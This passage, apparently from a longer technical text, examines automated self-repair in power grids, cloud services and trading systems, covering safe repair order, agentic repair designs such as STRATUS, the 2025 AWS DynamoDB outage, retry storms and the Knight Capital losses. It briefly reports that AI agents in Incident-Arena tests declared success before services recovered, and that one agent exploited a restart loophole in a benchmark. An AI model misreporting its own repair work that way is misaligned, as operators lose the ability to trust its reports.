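Newer figures come from the utilities themselves. *Self-Healing Networks Improve Reliability for More Than 500,000 Customers* (Hooks, 2026) reports that Entergy, which serves customers in four southern states, had nearly 400 self-restoring networks by May 2026. The company says these networks avoided 188,792 interruptions and 24.3 million minutes of outage across 293 events in 2025, up from 13.4 million minutes across 248 events in 2024. The minutes avoided per event rose by about half, although the number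 of customers spared per event fell slightly. Most of the growth in minutes avoided therefore comes from a longer estimated outage for each customer, which could reflect worse storms or a different way of estimating.

T&D World's *Duke Energy's Smart, Self-Healing Technology Avoids More Than 280,000 Extended Power Outages* reports that Duke Energy Florida's technology covered 82 percent of customers in 2025 and can cut the number affected by an outage by as much as 75 percent. A feeder with four equal sections achieves that maximum when everything works. Neither company's figures include the total number of interruptions there would have been without the technology, so nobody can use them to check whether the average cut has improved since 2014.

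### The order of a safe repair

Before switching customers to a neighbouring feeder, the system at Pepco Holdings, one of the five utilities in the government report, checks how much power they were using before the fault, to make sure the feeder won't overload. A safe repair starts with a check like this. An automatic system should then try the repair on a small scale, verify that it worked, widen it in steps, undo it if the results get worse, and record what happened.

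Suppose 4 percent of the web shop's checkouts start to fail after a new release, and the proposed repair is to go back to the previous version. The software first checks that the old version is still available and can read the current data, that nine servers can carry the load while the tenth restarts, and that no other repair is under way. It also records the current failure rate so that it can check later whether the rate has fallen. Then it rolls back one server.

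Verification takes longer than people tend to expect. If each server handles five checkouts a minute and the rollback did nothing, there is still an 82 percent chance that all five checkouts in the first minute will succeed. The chance of an unbroken run of successes without a real repair falls below 5 percent only after about 75 checkouts, or 15 minutes. Requiring agents to wait this long might have prevented some of the failures in the Incident-Arena tests, where agents declared success before the service had recovered.

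If the first server passes, the software can roll back three more and then the rest. If failures rise or a new error appears, it should restore the newer version and stop, since repeated attempts can make an outage larger. It should record the symptoms, the action, the result and anything it reversed. If the record shows that the same program has restarted 20 times this month, an engineer can tell that the restarts are hiding a fault.

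Some faults leave no time to test a repair first. A utility can't spend 15 minutes testing one switch on a feeder while 2,000 customers wait for power, so utilities test repairs in advance. NSTAR, which serves Boston, first had its software propose switching plans for an operator to confirm. It tested all 166 of its automatic restoration schemes this way before letting them act alone in 2013. Georgia Power tested its software on a simulator, which removed the need for field trials.

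Trials also reveal practical problems that planning would miss. In several places, NSTAR's radio network did not reach the new switches well enough to control them. The utilities found that the communications network has to be tougher than the power network, because it has to work when the power lines are down. Batteries were among the most common failures. Southern Company needed 20 templates for its feeders, but its suppliers had offered two or three.

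### Fixed rules first, then an agent

An AI agent may skip a check or stop too early, so designers build the steps of a safe repair, in order, into the software around it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for data pipelines, the chains of programs that collect data, reshape it and deliver it to reports or models. The design has eight stages: detect, triage, diagnose, plan, approve, repair, verify and learn.

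Fixed rules match known faults to proven repairs. This costs less and is more predictable than calling a language model. If no rule fits, four agents take over. One groups related alerts and estimates how much of the pipeline the fault affects. Another investigates and must cite evidence for its diagnosis. A third plans the repair, but may only choose from a fixed list. If nothing on the list fits, it hands the investigation to an engineer. After the repair, the fourth agent repeats the checks that found the fault and monitors the pipeline for a set period before closing the case.

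The approval a planned repair needs before the system carries it out depends on the risk. In the example policy, the system may retry a failed task on its own, up to five times a day for each pipeline. To reload a missing batch of data, it needs one engineer's approval and a diagnosis with a confidence of at least 0.8. Only a person may change the structure of a database.

In one worked example, another team renames a data column from "customer_id" to "cust_id" without warning. The next load, which 14 data models and two dashboards depend on, fails its check. The diagnosis agent compares the new structure with the last one that worked and finds the rename. The planner drafts a small code change, an engineer approves it, and the system applies it, reloads the missing data and repeats the failed check.

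When the same diagnosis and repair keep recurring, engineers can turn them into a fixed rule, so the agents gradually handle less of the familiar work. But the pipeline sometimes recovers by coincidence, and the system then records a useless repair as a success. The design therefore notes whether a person or only the automatic check confirmed each recovery.

Eshun and colleagues recommend the design but have built only a small demonstration, so there are no success rates to judge it by. Sending known faults to fixed rules is easy to defend even without success rates. The confidence threshold of 0.8 is more doubtful, because it is meaningful only if the agent is right about four times in five when it reports that level of confidence. An operator would have to measure this on past incidents before relying on the threshold.

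### Undoing repairs that leave the system worse

STRATUS has been tested, and it puts more weight on undoing mistakes. Two of its four agents detect and diagnose faults and can only read data. A third makes changes and a fourth reverses them, and only one agent can change the system at a time.

The repair agent works in transactions, a term from databases for a group of changes that either all take effect or all get reversed. It saves the current state, runs up to 20 commands and then compares the system's severity score with the score at the start:

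Severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service promises + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights (w) set how much each kind of problem counts. If the system is still running and the score is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the saved state.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the score is 15 before the agent shuts down a program, patches it and restarts it. The score rises to 22 while the program is off and ends at 11, so the patch stays. If the patch is faulty, the score ends at 30, and the undo agent returns the system to a score of 15. It is important to judge a repair only by its end result because many good repairs begin by taking something offline.

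Since no transaction can end with a higher score than it started with, no series of them can either. Chen and colleagues prove this formally, assuming that undo restores the saved state exactly and that no other agent makes changes at the same time. Even with this guarantee, customers are still affected while the score is at 22. A traffic surge during a good repair may also raise the score, and the software will then reverse the repair. The score only counts problems that trigger alerts, so a repair that lost every tenth order without an error message would count as a success.

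Desired-state control makes the undo fairly simple. The software saves each old declaration before changing it. To undo the changes, it restores the old declarations in reverse order, and Kubernetes then changes the system to match them. STRATUS refuses commands that it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The tests used repair problems from two of the older benchmarks, with the language model GPT-4o:

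| Agent | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | Average time | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 13.5 minutes | 50.0% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 3.7 minutes | 9.2% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 1.2 minutes | Not tested |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 20.4 minutes | Not tested |

The last row is the best evidence that undo helps. Without undo, the agent spent more time on retries but solved only three problems instead of nine, apparently because each failed attempt left more damage for the next one. But the agent still needs a good plan. With the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, the full system also solved only three.

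The comparison with other agents is weaker. On AIOpsLab, the agent solved three more problems than the benchmark's own agent. On ITBench, Chen and colleagues found that it benefited from the restart loophole in eight problems, so that result mostly measures how readily it restarts things.

The number of attempts the agent needed also matters to operators. Its first plan worked on only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, and it retried at least five times on more than 30 percent of them. On a live service, customers would have felt the effects of every attempt. The agent used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably need fewer attempts.

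Checking a plan before it runs can spare customers some failed repairs. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a recovery design for services built from many small programs. An agent can use only seven kinds of action in its plan, and a separate program checks the plan's scope and looks for conflicts. If the program rejects the plan, it returns the exact rule the plan broke, and the agent may try up to three times. This check blocks forbidden actions but cannot show that a permitted one will help, so it works best alongside a way to undo repairs.

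Evidence from real services is still scarce. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) recommends that applications built on AI agents include both undo and checks against the live system, but notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing a repair is impractical when it affects an application's own data or anything outside the system. Deleted data is the clearest case, because restoring last night's backup does not bring back today's orders. It is safer to hide unwanted records for a month before erasing them.

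Once a payment leaves the system, refunding it takes a second payment, and the recipient may already have spent the money. Retrying a payment is also risky. If a program sends $500 and the payment goes through but the reply is lost, a retry sends another $500. Giving each payment a unique number lets the receiving bank recognise and reject the repeat.

Driving a vehicle back to where it started does not undo a collision or a two-minute delay to an ambulance it blocked. Switching power can also do irreversible harm, because restoring current to a line that a crew is repairing can kill someone. Crews therefore lock the switches open before they touch the line, and the software must not be able to override the lock.

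In all these cases the check has to come before the action. Operators can also arrange a repair so that the irreversible step comes last. To replace a failing database, for example, the web shop could copy the orders to a new one, compare the totals, switch customers to it, and keep the old database for a week before deleting it. If the new database is missing some orders, the shop can still recover them from the old one.

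## When automatic repair makes a failure worse

Automatic repairs can interfere with one another. One program may delete data that another has just put into use, or take working machines out of service because a third program is running late. Both happened on 19 and 20 October 2025, when Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia data centres. Signal stopped working, and Slack, Zoom and thousands of websites had trouble, according to Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* AWS's own report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), is detailed enough to follow the failure step by step. All times for this outage are Pacific.

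### How a database lost its addresses

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells and uses to run many of its other services. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical address of a load balancer. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region (a group of data centres serving one area). AWS often adds capacity or moves traffic between them, so software keeps the addresses up to date.

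One program, the planner, monitors the load balancers and writes plans that list which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply the plans to the directory. They run in separate groups of data centres and do the same work, so plans still take effect if one copy fails.

With invented plan numbers, the failure happened like this:

1. Enactor A takes plan 110, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and starts applying it to one address after another.
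2. Enactor A gets held up, and the planner writes many newer plans in the meantime.
3. Enactor B applies plan 145 to every address and begins deleting plans that are much older.
4. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 145 with plan 110, without repeating its check.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so old, and the main address is left with no entries.

After this happened at 11:48 PM, any program that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got an empty answer and could not open a new connection.

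In a conference talk, Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team partly answered Gergely's question about why one enactor had become so slow. Kazuya transcribed the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The enactors use a lock on each address to take turns, and one that finds the lock taken waits before trying again. Normally all three fail to get the lock about equally often. That night the same enactor failed several times in a row, and the repeated waiting put it far behind.

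### Why the automation could not put them back

The planner and the other enactors were still running, so the next plan should have fixed the problem within minutes. But each update also had to record the plan it replaced, so that engineers could return to it if the new one was bad. The previous plan no longer existed, and the software could not handle a record that pointed to a missing plan. Because the record and the update had to succeed or fail together, every update failed.

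Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure: the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Engineers had added each one to make the system more reliable.

People therefore had to make the repair. The responsible team took 15 minutes to find the alarm that pointed directly to the cause among the hundreds they received. Many of their tools for changing addresses also relied on the enactor, so they repaired some of those first. They restored the addresses at 2:25 AM. Some customers had to wait until 2:40 because other computers had stored the empty answer and kept reusing it.

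### A backlog that outlasted its cause

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, did not recover when the database did. A management program contacts each of EC2's physical machines every few minutes to renew a lease, a record that the program controls that machine. The program starts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since 11:48 PM. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones.

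At 2:25 AM the program began re-establishing leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, so its engineers cautiously tried several measures. At 4:14 AM they restricted incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. Every physical machine had a lease again by 5:28 AM, three hours after the database had recovered.

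The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Customers could once again start servers, but many of the servers had no working connection until their settings arrived. Delivery times returned to normal at 10:36 AM.

### Health checks that removed working capacity

The late network settings then made the health checks on AWS's load balancers unreliable. The checking system was putting new servers into service before their settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. These checks alternated between failing and passing, and the software removed working capacity from the directory after each failure and put it back after each success.

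These constant changes put more load on the checking system and slowed it down. The delayed checks triggered automatic failover, which took capacity in whole groups of data centres out of service. Some customers' applications no longer had enough capacity for their traffic. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 AM, and its engineers switched automatic failover off at 9:36 AM. This brought all the healthy capacity back into use and stopped the extra connection errors. The engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 PM, after EC2 had recovered.

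Other automatic repairs failed because they needed new servers. Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, normally replaces a machine when its security credentials expire. During the outage it started replacements that could not finish, which left customers' databases unusable. AWS did not restore the last of these databases until 4:05 AM on 21 October.

### What AWS changed

| System | What went wrong | Remedy |
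|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's addresses | An old plan replaced a new one | Switch the automation off worldwide, fix the timing fault and add protections against wrong plans |
| Load balancers | Failover removed too much working capacity | Limit how much capacity one load balancer may remove when health checks fail |
| EC2's leases | Recovery work collapsed under its own backlog | Test the recovery process at large scale |
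| EC2's network settings | A backlog delayed new servers | Accept less new work as the queue grows |

AWS finished switching off the address automation in every region at 5:38 AM on 20 October, before its engineers knew exactly how the timing fault worked. DynamoDB kept running on its existing addresses. This was possible because AWS adds capacity to DynamoDB well before it needs it, and could go a while without adding more. The automation was running again worldwide by 28 October.

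To check the fix, the engineers built a formal model, a mathematical description that a computer can search for sequences of events that break a stated rule. The model showed that the original design was sound and that later code changes had introduced the fault, so a model made only at the design stage would have missed it. An AI assistant, Amazon Q, helped compare the model with the code. But when it searched the logs, it picked out a failure that occurred more than a minute after the outage began and was an effect, not the cause.

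### Self-sustaining overload

The lease backlog is an example of self-sustaining overload, in which a system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the original problem has gone. Engineers already had various names for such failures, including retry storms and death spirals. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a common framework for them, based on years of running large systems. Brooker (2021) welcomed the attention to the problem but thought the paper overstated its novelty, because specialists in control systems and operations research already knew similar effects well.

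In a hypothetical example, a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a customer's program gets no answer within two seconds, it stops waiting and sends the request again, up to four times in total. A backup job then cuts the service's capacity to 600 requests a second for one minute. A queue forms, and soon every request waits more than two seconds. The service still processes the queue, but the customers' programs have stopped waiting for those answers, so nearly all the work is wasted. The programs now send each request four times, which raises the load to 800 × 4 = 3,200 requests a second.

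When the backup ends, the service can again handle 1,000 requests a second. But it is receiving 3,200, so the queue stays long, answers still arrive late and the repeats continue. The service recovers only if new requests fall below 250 a second, because each is sent four times (250 × 4 = 1,000), or if the operator more than triples its capacity. Restarting the service empties the queue, but repeated requests can quickly fill it again. This may be why AWS's engineers also restricted incoming work when they restarted the lease managers.

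Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a general formula for the load below which a system will always recover once the trigger has gone:

Stable load = normal capacity ÷ largest possible amplification

Amplification is the factor by which the system's reactions multiply the work or reduce the capacity. In the example it is four. The number of repeats therefore makes a great difference:

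| Retry rule | Load from 800 new requests if all fail | Stable load |
|---|---|---|
| Never send again | 800 | 1,000 |
| Send twice in all | 1,600 | 500 |
| Send four times in all | 3,200 | 250 |
| No limit | Keeps growing | None |
| Repeats may add at most 10 percent | 880 | 909 |

The last rule still lets customers' programs recover from an occasional lost request. It also keeps the load under 1,000, so the service clears its queue on its own after the backup. Waiting longer between attempts helps too, but if every request is still sent four times, the load eventually reaches the same level.

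The service works normally at between 250 and 1,000 new requests a second until a trigger occurs. Huang and colleagues call this the vulnerable state and note that operators choose it because it is cheaper. In their example, a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache that answers nine requests in ten lets the system serve 3,000. If the cache fails, the database may receive ten times what it can handle. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko, one of the paper's co-authors, argues that operators can accept this state if they understand their workloads and protect the vulnerable parts. That seems reasonable, because the service in the example would need more than three times its present capacity to be completely safe, and few companies would pay for that when a limit on retries achieves nearly the same result.

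Huang and colleagues found 22 failures of this kind at 11 organisations, and attributed at least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade to such failures. Retries kept the failure going in more than half of the cases. In over half, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by refusing requests. The study relied on public incident reports, some of which gave little detail, so it shows that the pattern recurs in serious outages but not how common it is among all incidents.

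Vulnerable systems are hard to find in advance because the failure depends on a particular combination of load, settings and timing. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, consider testing infeasible without first narrowing down the combinations. They use mathematical models and simulations to find dangerous conditions, then run a more realistic imitation of the service under those conditions.

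### The outage of December 2021

An earlier AWS outage in the same region, on 7 December 2021, also began with automation. AWS (2021) reports that an automatic increase in one service's capacity set off a surge of connections from programs on the company's internal network. The surge overwhelmed the devices linking that network to the main one. As connections slowed and failed, the programs tried again, which added to the congestion. A hidden defect kept them from waiting long enough between attempts. Huang and colleagues class the outage as a self-sustaining overload.

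The operators lost their live monitoring because it ran on the congested network. They worked from logs instead, noticed errors in the internal directory, and spent the first two hours moving its traffic elsewhere. This helped several services but did not end the congestion. Their tools for deploying changes ran on the same network, which slowed the repair further. The network devices took nearly seven hours to recover fully.

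In 2025, by contrast, the engineers had far too many alarms. More alarms would not have helped much in either case. Operators need a few measurements that travel over a separate network, and an agreed order for checking them when hundreds of alarms arrive at once.

### Where the designs were weak

A check is reliable only while the facts it tested remain true. The delayed enactor compared the ages of two plans once, then acted on the result long afterwards. A safer design makes the check part of the change, so that the change fails if those facts are no longer true. The enactors already did this for their lock, and began every update by confirming that they still held it. A similar condition on the plan's age would probably have rejected the old plan. A rule against deleting any plan in use would also have kept the addresses in place.

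Having three enactors protected DynamoDB from broken machines but not from a flaw in the program they all ran. Extra copies, like repeated health checks, help much less when they can all fail for the same reason, and the missing plan stopped all three enactors. The timing fault could only happen with more than one enactor, because it involved one overwriting another's newer plan. AWS had to switch the software off worldwide because every region ran it.

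AWS could have had different teams write different enactors, but that would be expensive and would create new ways for the enactors to conflict. Instead, it plans to divide DynamoDB into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the customers and manage their own addresses. This reduces the number of customers one bad update can affect. Cells protect less against a flaw that appears under the same conditions everywhere, because they would presumably run the same code.

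Several of the control loops also acted on one another's output. The health checks treated a missing network setting as a sign of a broken machine, and failover treated problems in the health-check system as a sign that a whole group of data centres was unhealthy. Neither loop could distinguish an equipment fault from a delay elsewhere in the automation. Operators can reduce the risk by having a loop wait when a system it depends on reports a backlog, but the loop might then respond late to a real fault during the backlog.

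The remaining weakness was in recovery paths that nobody had used at full scale. For example, AWS's website for support cases switched to another region as designed, but a system that supplied account details then returned invalid responses. The website could bypass that system only when it didn't respond, so the invalid responses locked out legitimate customers.

Howard described a related dilemma. Most new address plans were for routine changes that could have taken hours, and if the planner had written fewer of them, the timing fault would never have surfaced. A slow path for routine changes and a fast one for emergencies would reduce the number of plans. However, engineers would rarely use the fast path and might not discover that it was broken until an emergency. A sensible compromise would be to send a few routine changes through the fast path every week to test it.

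### Limiting how fast a system repairs itself

A rate limit on repair restricts how much a system may change at once or within a given time, whatever the reason for the change. Its main advantage is that engineers do not have to predict the fault. For example, AWS did not need to foresee that network settings would arrive late to decide that one load balancer should not remove most of its own capacity.

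Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* describes how a "killer health check" can turn a small failure into a large one. When an overloaded server fails its check, the load balancer moves its work to healthy servers, which then become overloaded and fail.

Suppose the web shop has ten servers, each able to handle 125 requests a second. At midday, when 1,000 requests a second are arriving, its checks report that four of the servers have failed.

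| Actual condition | No limit on removals | At most two servers removed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten servers are healthy | Six servers get 167 requests each and become overloaded | Eight servers get 125 each and every request succeeds |
| Four servers are dead | Six servers get 167 requests each and become overloaded | Six working servers get 125 each, and two dead ones waste a quarter of the requests |

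The limit helps even when the alarm is correct, because losing a quarter of the requests is better than losing nearly all of them. But it would do harm at three in the morning, when the shop receives only 50 requests a second. The six working servers could easily handle all of them, yet a quarter would still go to dead machines. The limit should therefore depend on how many servers the current traffic needs.

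A limit on how many servers the system can remove at once isn't enough. A faulty loop could replace two healthy servers every ten minutes all night without exceeding it, so the shop also needs an hourly limit. When the system reaches either limit, it should stop replacing servers and alert an engineer, because several simultaneous failures often have a common cause that more replacements won't fix.

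Rate limits also slow repairs when a large failure is real. If a company loses 400 servers and may replace only 20 an hour, the repair takes 20 hours. An engineer therefore needs the authority to raise the limit and a way to do so that does not depend on the system under repair.

### The failures that automation prevents

Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concludes that automation caused the 2025 outage and made recovery harder, but also that automation normally keeps AWS running. Prevented failures rarely appear in public records. Howard similarly said that customers notice his work only when it goes wrong.

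Some engineers thought the reaction to the outage was excessive. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who put availability at 99.84 percent over the previous year and 99.95 percent over five years, or about 14 hours of outage in one year and 22 hours in five. These figures suggest that AWS is usually very dependable, but they don't show how dependable it would have been with less automation or with tighter limits on it.

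Studies of incidents have a related gap. *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) presents research based on the VOID, a public collection of incident reports. An abstract for the same research, GOTO Copenhagen's *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, describes automation as playing several roles in incidents, often competing ones. The VOID can show how automation contributes to failures, but it contains few cases where a repair worked and nobody had anything to report.

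Whether automatic repair does more good than harm can depend on how many customers each fault would otherwise have affected. Suppose, using invented figures, that automation fixes 2,000 faults a year, and each would otherwise have cut off 1 percent of customers for ten minutes. The repairs then prevent an average of 2,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 200 minutes of outage per customer each year. If the automation also causes one 15-hour outage for everyone every five years, that adds an average of 180 minutes a year, so the automation does slightly more good than harm. If each fault would have affected only 0.5 percent of customers, the repairs prevent only 100 minutes a year and the automation does more harm than good. A fair comparison would also count the outages that people would cause by doing the same work by hand, which could be considerable.

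To replace these guesses, an operator would need to publish how many automatic repairs its system made, how many were necessary, how many made things worse, and how long people take to fix similar faults. AWS may have useful evidence from the days in October when its address automation was off. It could report how many changes its engineers made by hand, how long those took, and whether customers noticed. This would provide some comparison, although a week of unusually careful work would not represent a normal year.

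The large outages are harder to measure because they are rare. A company that has had one large outage in five years cannot tell from that record alone whether to expect one a year or one every two hundred years. Several companies would have to pool their records, including years when nothing went wrong and times when a rate limit stopped a repair that would have done harm.

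## Limiting and stopping automated systems in finance

Limiting how much an automated system may do in a given time is especially useful in finance, because losses can grow faster than people can react. A trading program can send thousands of orders while an engineer is reading the first alarm. Trades are also hard to reverse once other people own the shares, and exchanges cancel them only when the price was plainly wrong. Brokers and exchanges therefore decide in advance what will stop trading, and software applies those rules automatically.

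### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made billions of dollars' worth of share trades that nobody wanted. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

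The program was a router, which takes a customer's order and splits it into smaller ones for different exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that made it stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages, but one technician left it off one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation.

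When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what the customers wanted. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's staff were sent warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 AM, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the AWS outage of 2025, engineers had to find the useful alarm among hundreds, whereas at Knight no one was responsible for reading the useful messages.

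After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the router when the account exceeded it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Flagged orders kept arriving, so those servers started Power Peg too. Rolling back the release made the problem worse because the fault was on the one server that had not received it, though a rollback is often the right repair. Disconnecting the router would have been safer than repairing it, but the SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that.

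By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight made over half of the trades while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets.

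### What a $5 million limit would have changed

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic loss limit of $5 million would have stopped the router after 30 seconds. The table uses invented delays to compare this with an alert at the same limit, where a person decides whether to stop the router.

| Who stops the router | Time from the start | Loss |
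|---|---|---|
| Software, at the limit | 30 seconds | $5 million |
| A person, five minutes after the alert | 5.5 minutes | $55 million |
| A person, 15 minutes after the alert | 15.5 minutes | $155 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The real loss did not grow this evenly, and part of it depended on the prices Knight got when it later disposed of the shares, which a program cannot calculate in advance. Positions are easier to measure. Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of them in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so at an even pace the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. That limit was suitable, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. One of its trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies when they lost too much.

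A loss limit also works when nobody has foreseen the fault. In October 2011, after a disaster exercise, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight responded by changing that system and adding an item to a checklist. Those changes could not have stopped the router in 2012, but a firm-wide loss limit would have applied to both failures.

A limit will sometimes stop a healthy system on a volatile day. If this happened ten times a year and lost the firm $200,000 in business each time, the limit would cost $2 million a year. It would still pay for itself if it prevented one loss like Knight's about every 225 years. A much tighter limit might stop the system every day, and staff would soon start overriding it.

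### Four layers of control

American markets have several layers of limits, which respond to different measurements.

| Control | Who applies it | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order check | The broker | A wrong price or size, a duplicate, or an order that would exceed a credit or capital limit | The software rejects the order |
| Kill switch | The broker or an exchange | A loss or position limit, or a person's decision | The software cancels the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones |
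| Price band | The exchanges | For most large shares, a price 5 percent from the average of the past five minutes | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Market-wide halt | All exchanges | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 percent in the S&P 500 index since the previous close | A 15-minute halt at the first two levels (before 3:25 PM), and no more trading that day at the third |

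Knight's order checks did not stop the errors because most of them ran before orders reached the router, which created the errors. The router had a check on prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212. Most of the individual orders would have looked normal anyway. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program that has bought 1,000 shares for a customer who asked for 1,000 should not buy any more, and software can check this without knowing why the program might buy more.

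The market-wide halt would not have helped either, since Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts. Price bands can also miss a slow error because the recent average they are based on moves with the price. A share falling by 1 percent a minute would stay about 3 percent below that average and never reach the edge of the band, but it would lose more than a third of its value in 45 minutes.

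A kill switch is the best match for a fault like Knight's. It should run outside the system it stops, or the same fault may disable both. Stopping a program can also leave a firm exposed. If the program normally buys shares and then sells futures to offset the risk, stopping it between the two steps leaves the shares unprotected. People may then have to close the remaining positions by hand to remove the remaining risk.

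### Why single shares got price bands

American exchanges had no shared rule for pausing trading in individual shares when prices collapsed on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what is now called the flash crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. Its account begins with a large investor selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, 75,000 in all, which are futures that track the S&P 500. The investor used a program set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

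Fast traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised trading volume, which the program used as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so it sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived. Its own sales also added to the volume. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that day, so the selling program may not have been the only cause.

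The fall spread to individual shares, and many firms' trading systems stopped automatically because prices had moved too far. Each firm had good reason to pause and check its data, but so many paused at once that most buyers and sellers left the market. The remaining orders included stub quotes, which are prices such as one cent or $100,000 that dealers posted only because they were required to quote a price, and never expected to trade at. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

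A limit inside each firm could not have prevented this, because the firms' own limits were part of the problem. The market lacked a pause that applied to everyone at once, which would have stopped trades while most participants were absent. Two weeks after the crash, Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the Senate that the agency was working with exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. A trial soon began with five-minute pauses for shares whose price had moved 10 percent in five minutes. Price bands later replaced these pauses, partly because a band prevents a bad trade instead of halting trading after it.

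### Whether halts calm a market

The best-known evidence in favour of halts comes from the same afternoon. The Chicago exchange that trades the E-Mini had a rule that paused trading when the next trades would have moved the price too far, and at 2:45 PM this rule stopped the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. The CFTC and SEC concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess their strategies and reset their programs. Many shares, which had no such pause, traded at absurd prices for several more minutes.

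The comparison is suggestive, but the E-Mini is one of the most heavily traded contracts in the world, so buyers might have returned anyway. The effect of the market-wide halts in March 2020 is also uncertain. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on four days that month, which stopped trading for 15 minutes each time. It never reached the next threshold, 13 percent, but nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halts.

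Halts can also increase selling before they begin. If an investor has to sell today and expects trading to stop at a 5 percent fall, it makes sense to sell at 4 percent. When many investors do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day at 7 percent. The index reached both levels on the rule's first day, and again three days later. Both times, the loss reached 7 percent within ten minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls. But selling resumed so quickly after each 15-minute pause that the pauses seem unlikely to have calmed investors.

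The two levels in China were only two percentage points apart, so investors who returned after the first halt could expect to lose access again almost immediately. The first two American levels are six points apart. This may explain some of the difference in outcomes, but two countries' experiences in different crises are not enough to prove it. A five-second pause without warning is also much harder for traders to anticipate than a halt triggered by a published percentage fall. But a published rule has the advantage that traders know when they will be able to trade again.

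Planned halts have a procedure for restarting, but technical failures may not, as the Tokyo Stock Exchange found when it lost a whole day of trading in 2020.

### An order that adjusts its own waiting time

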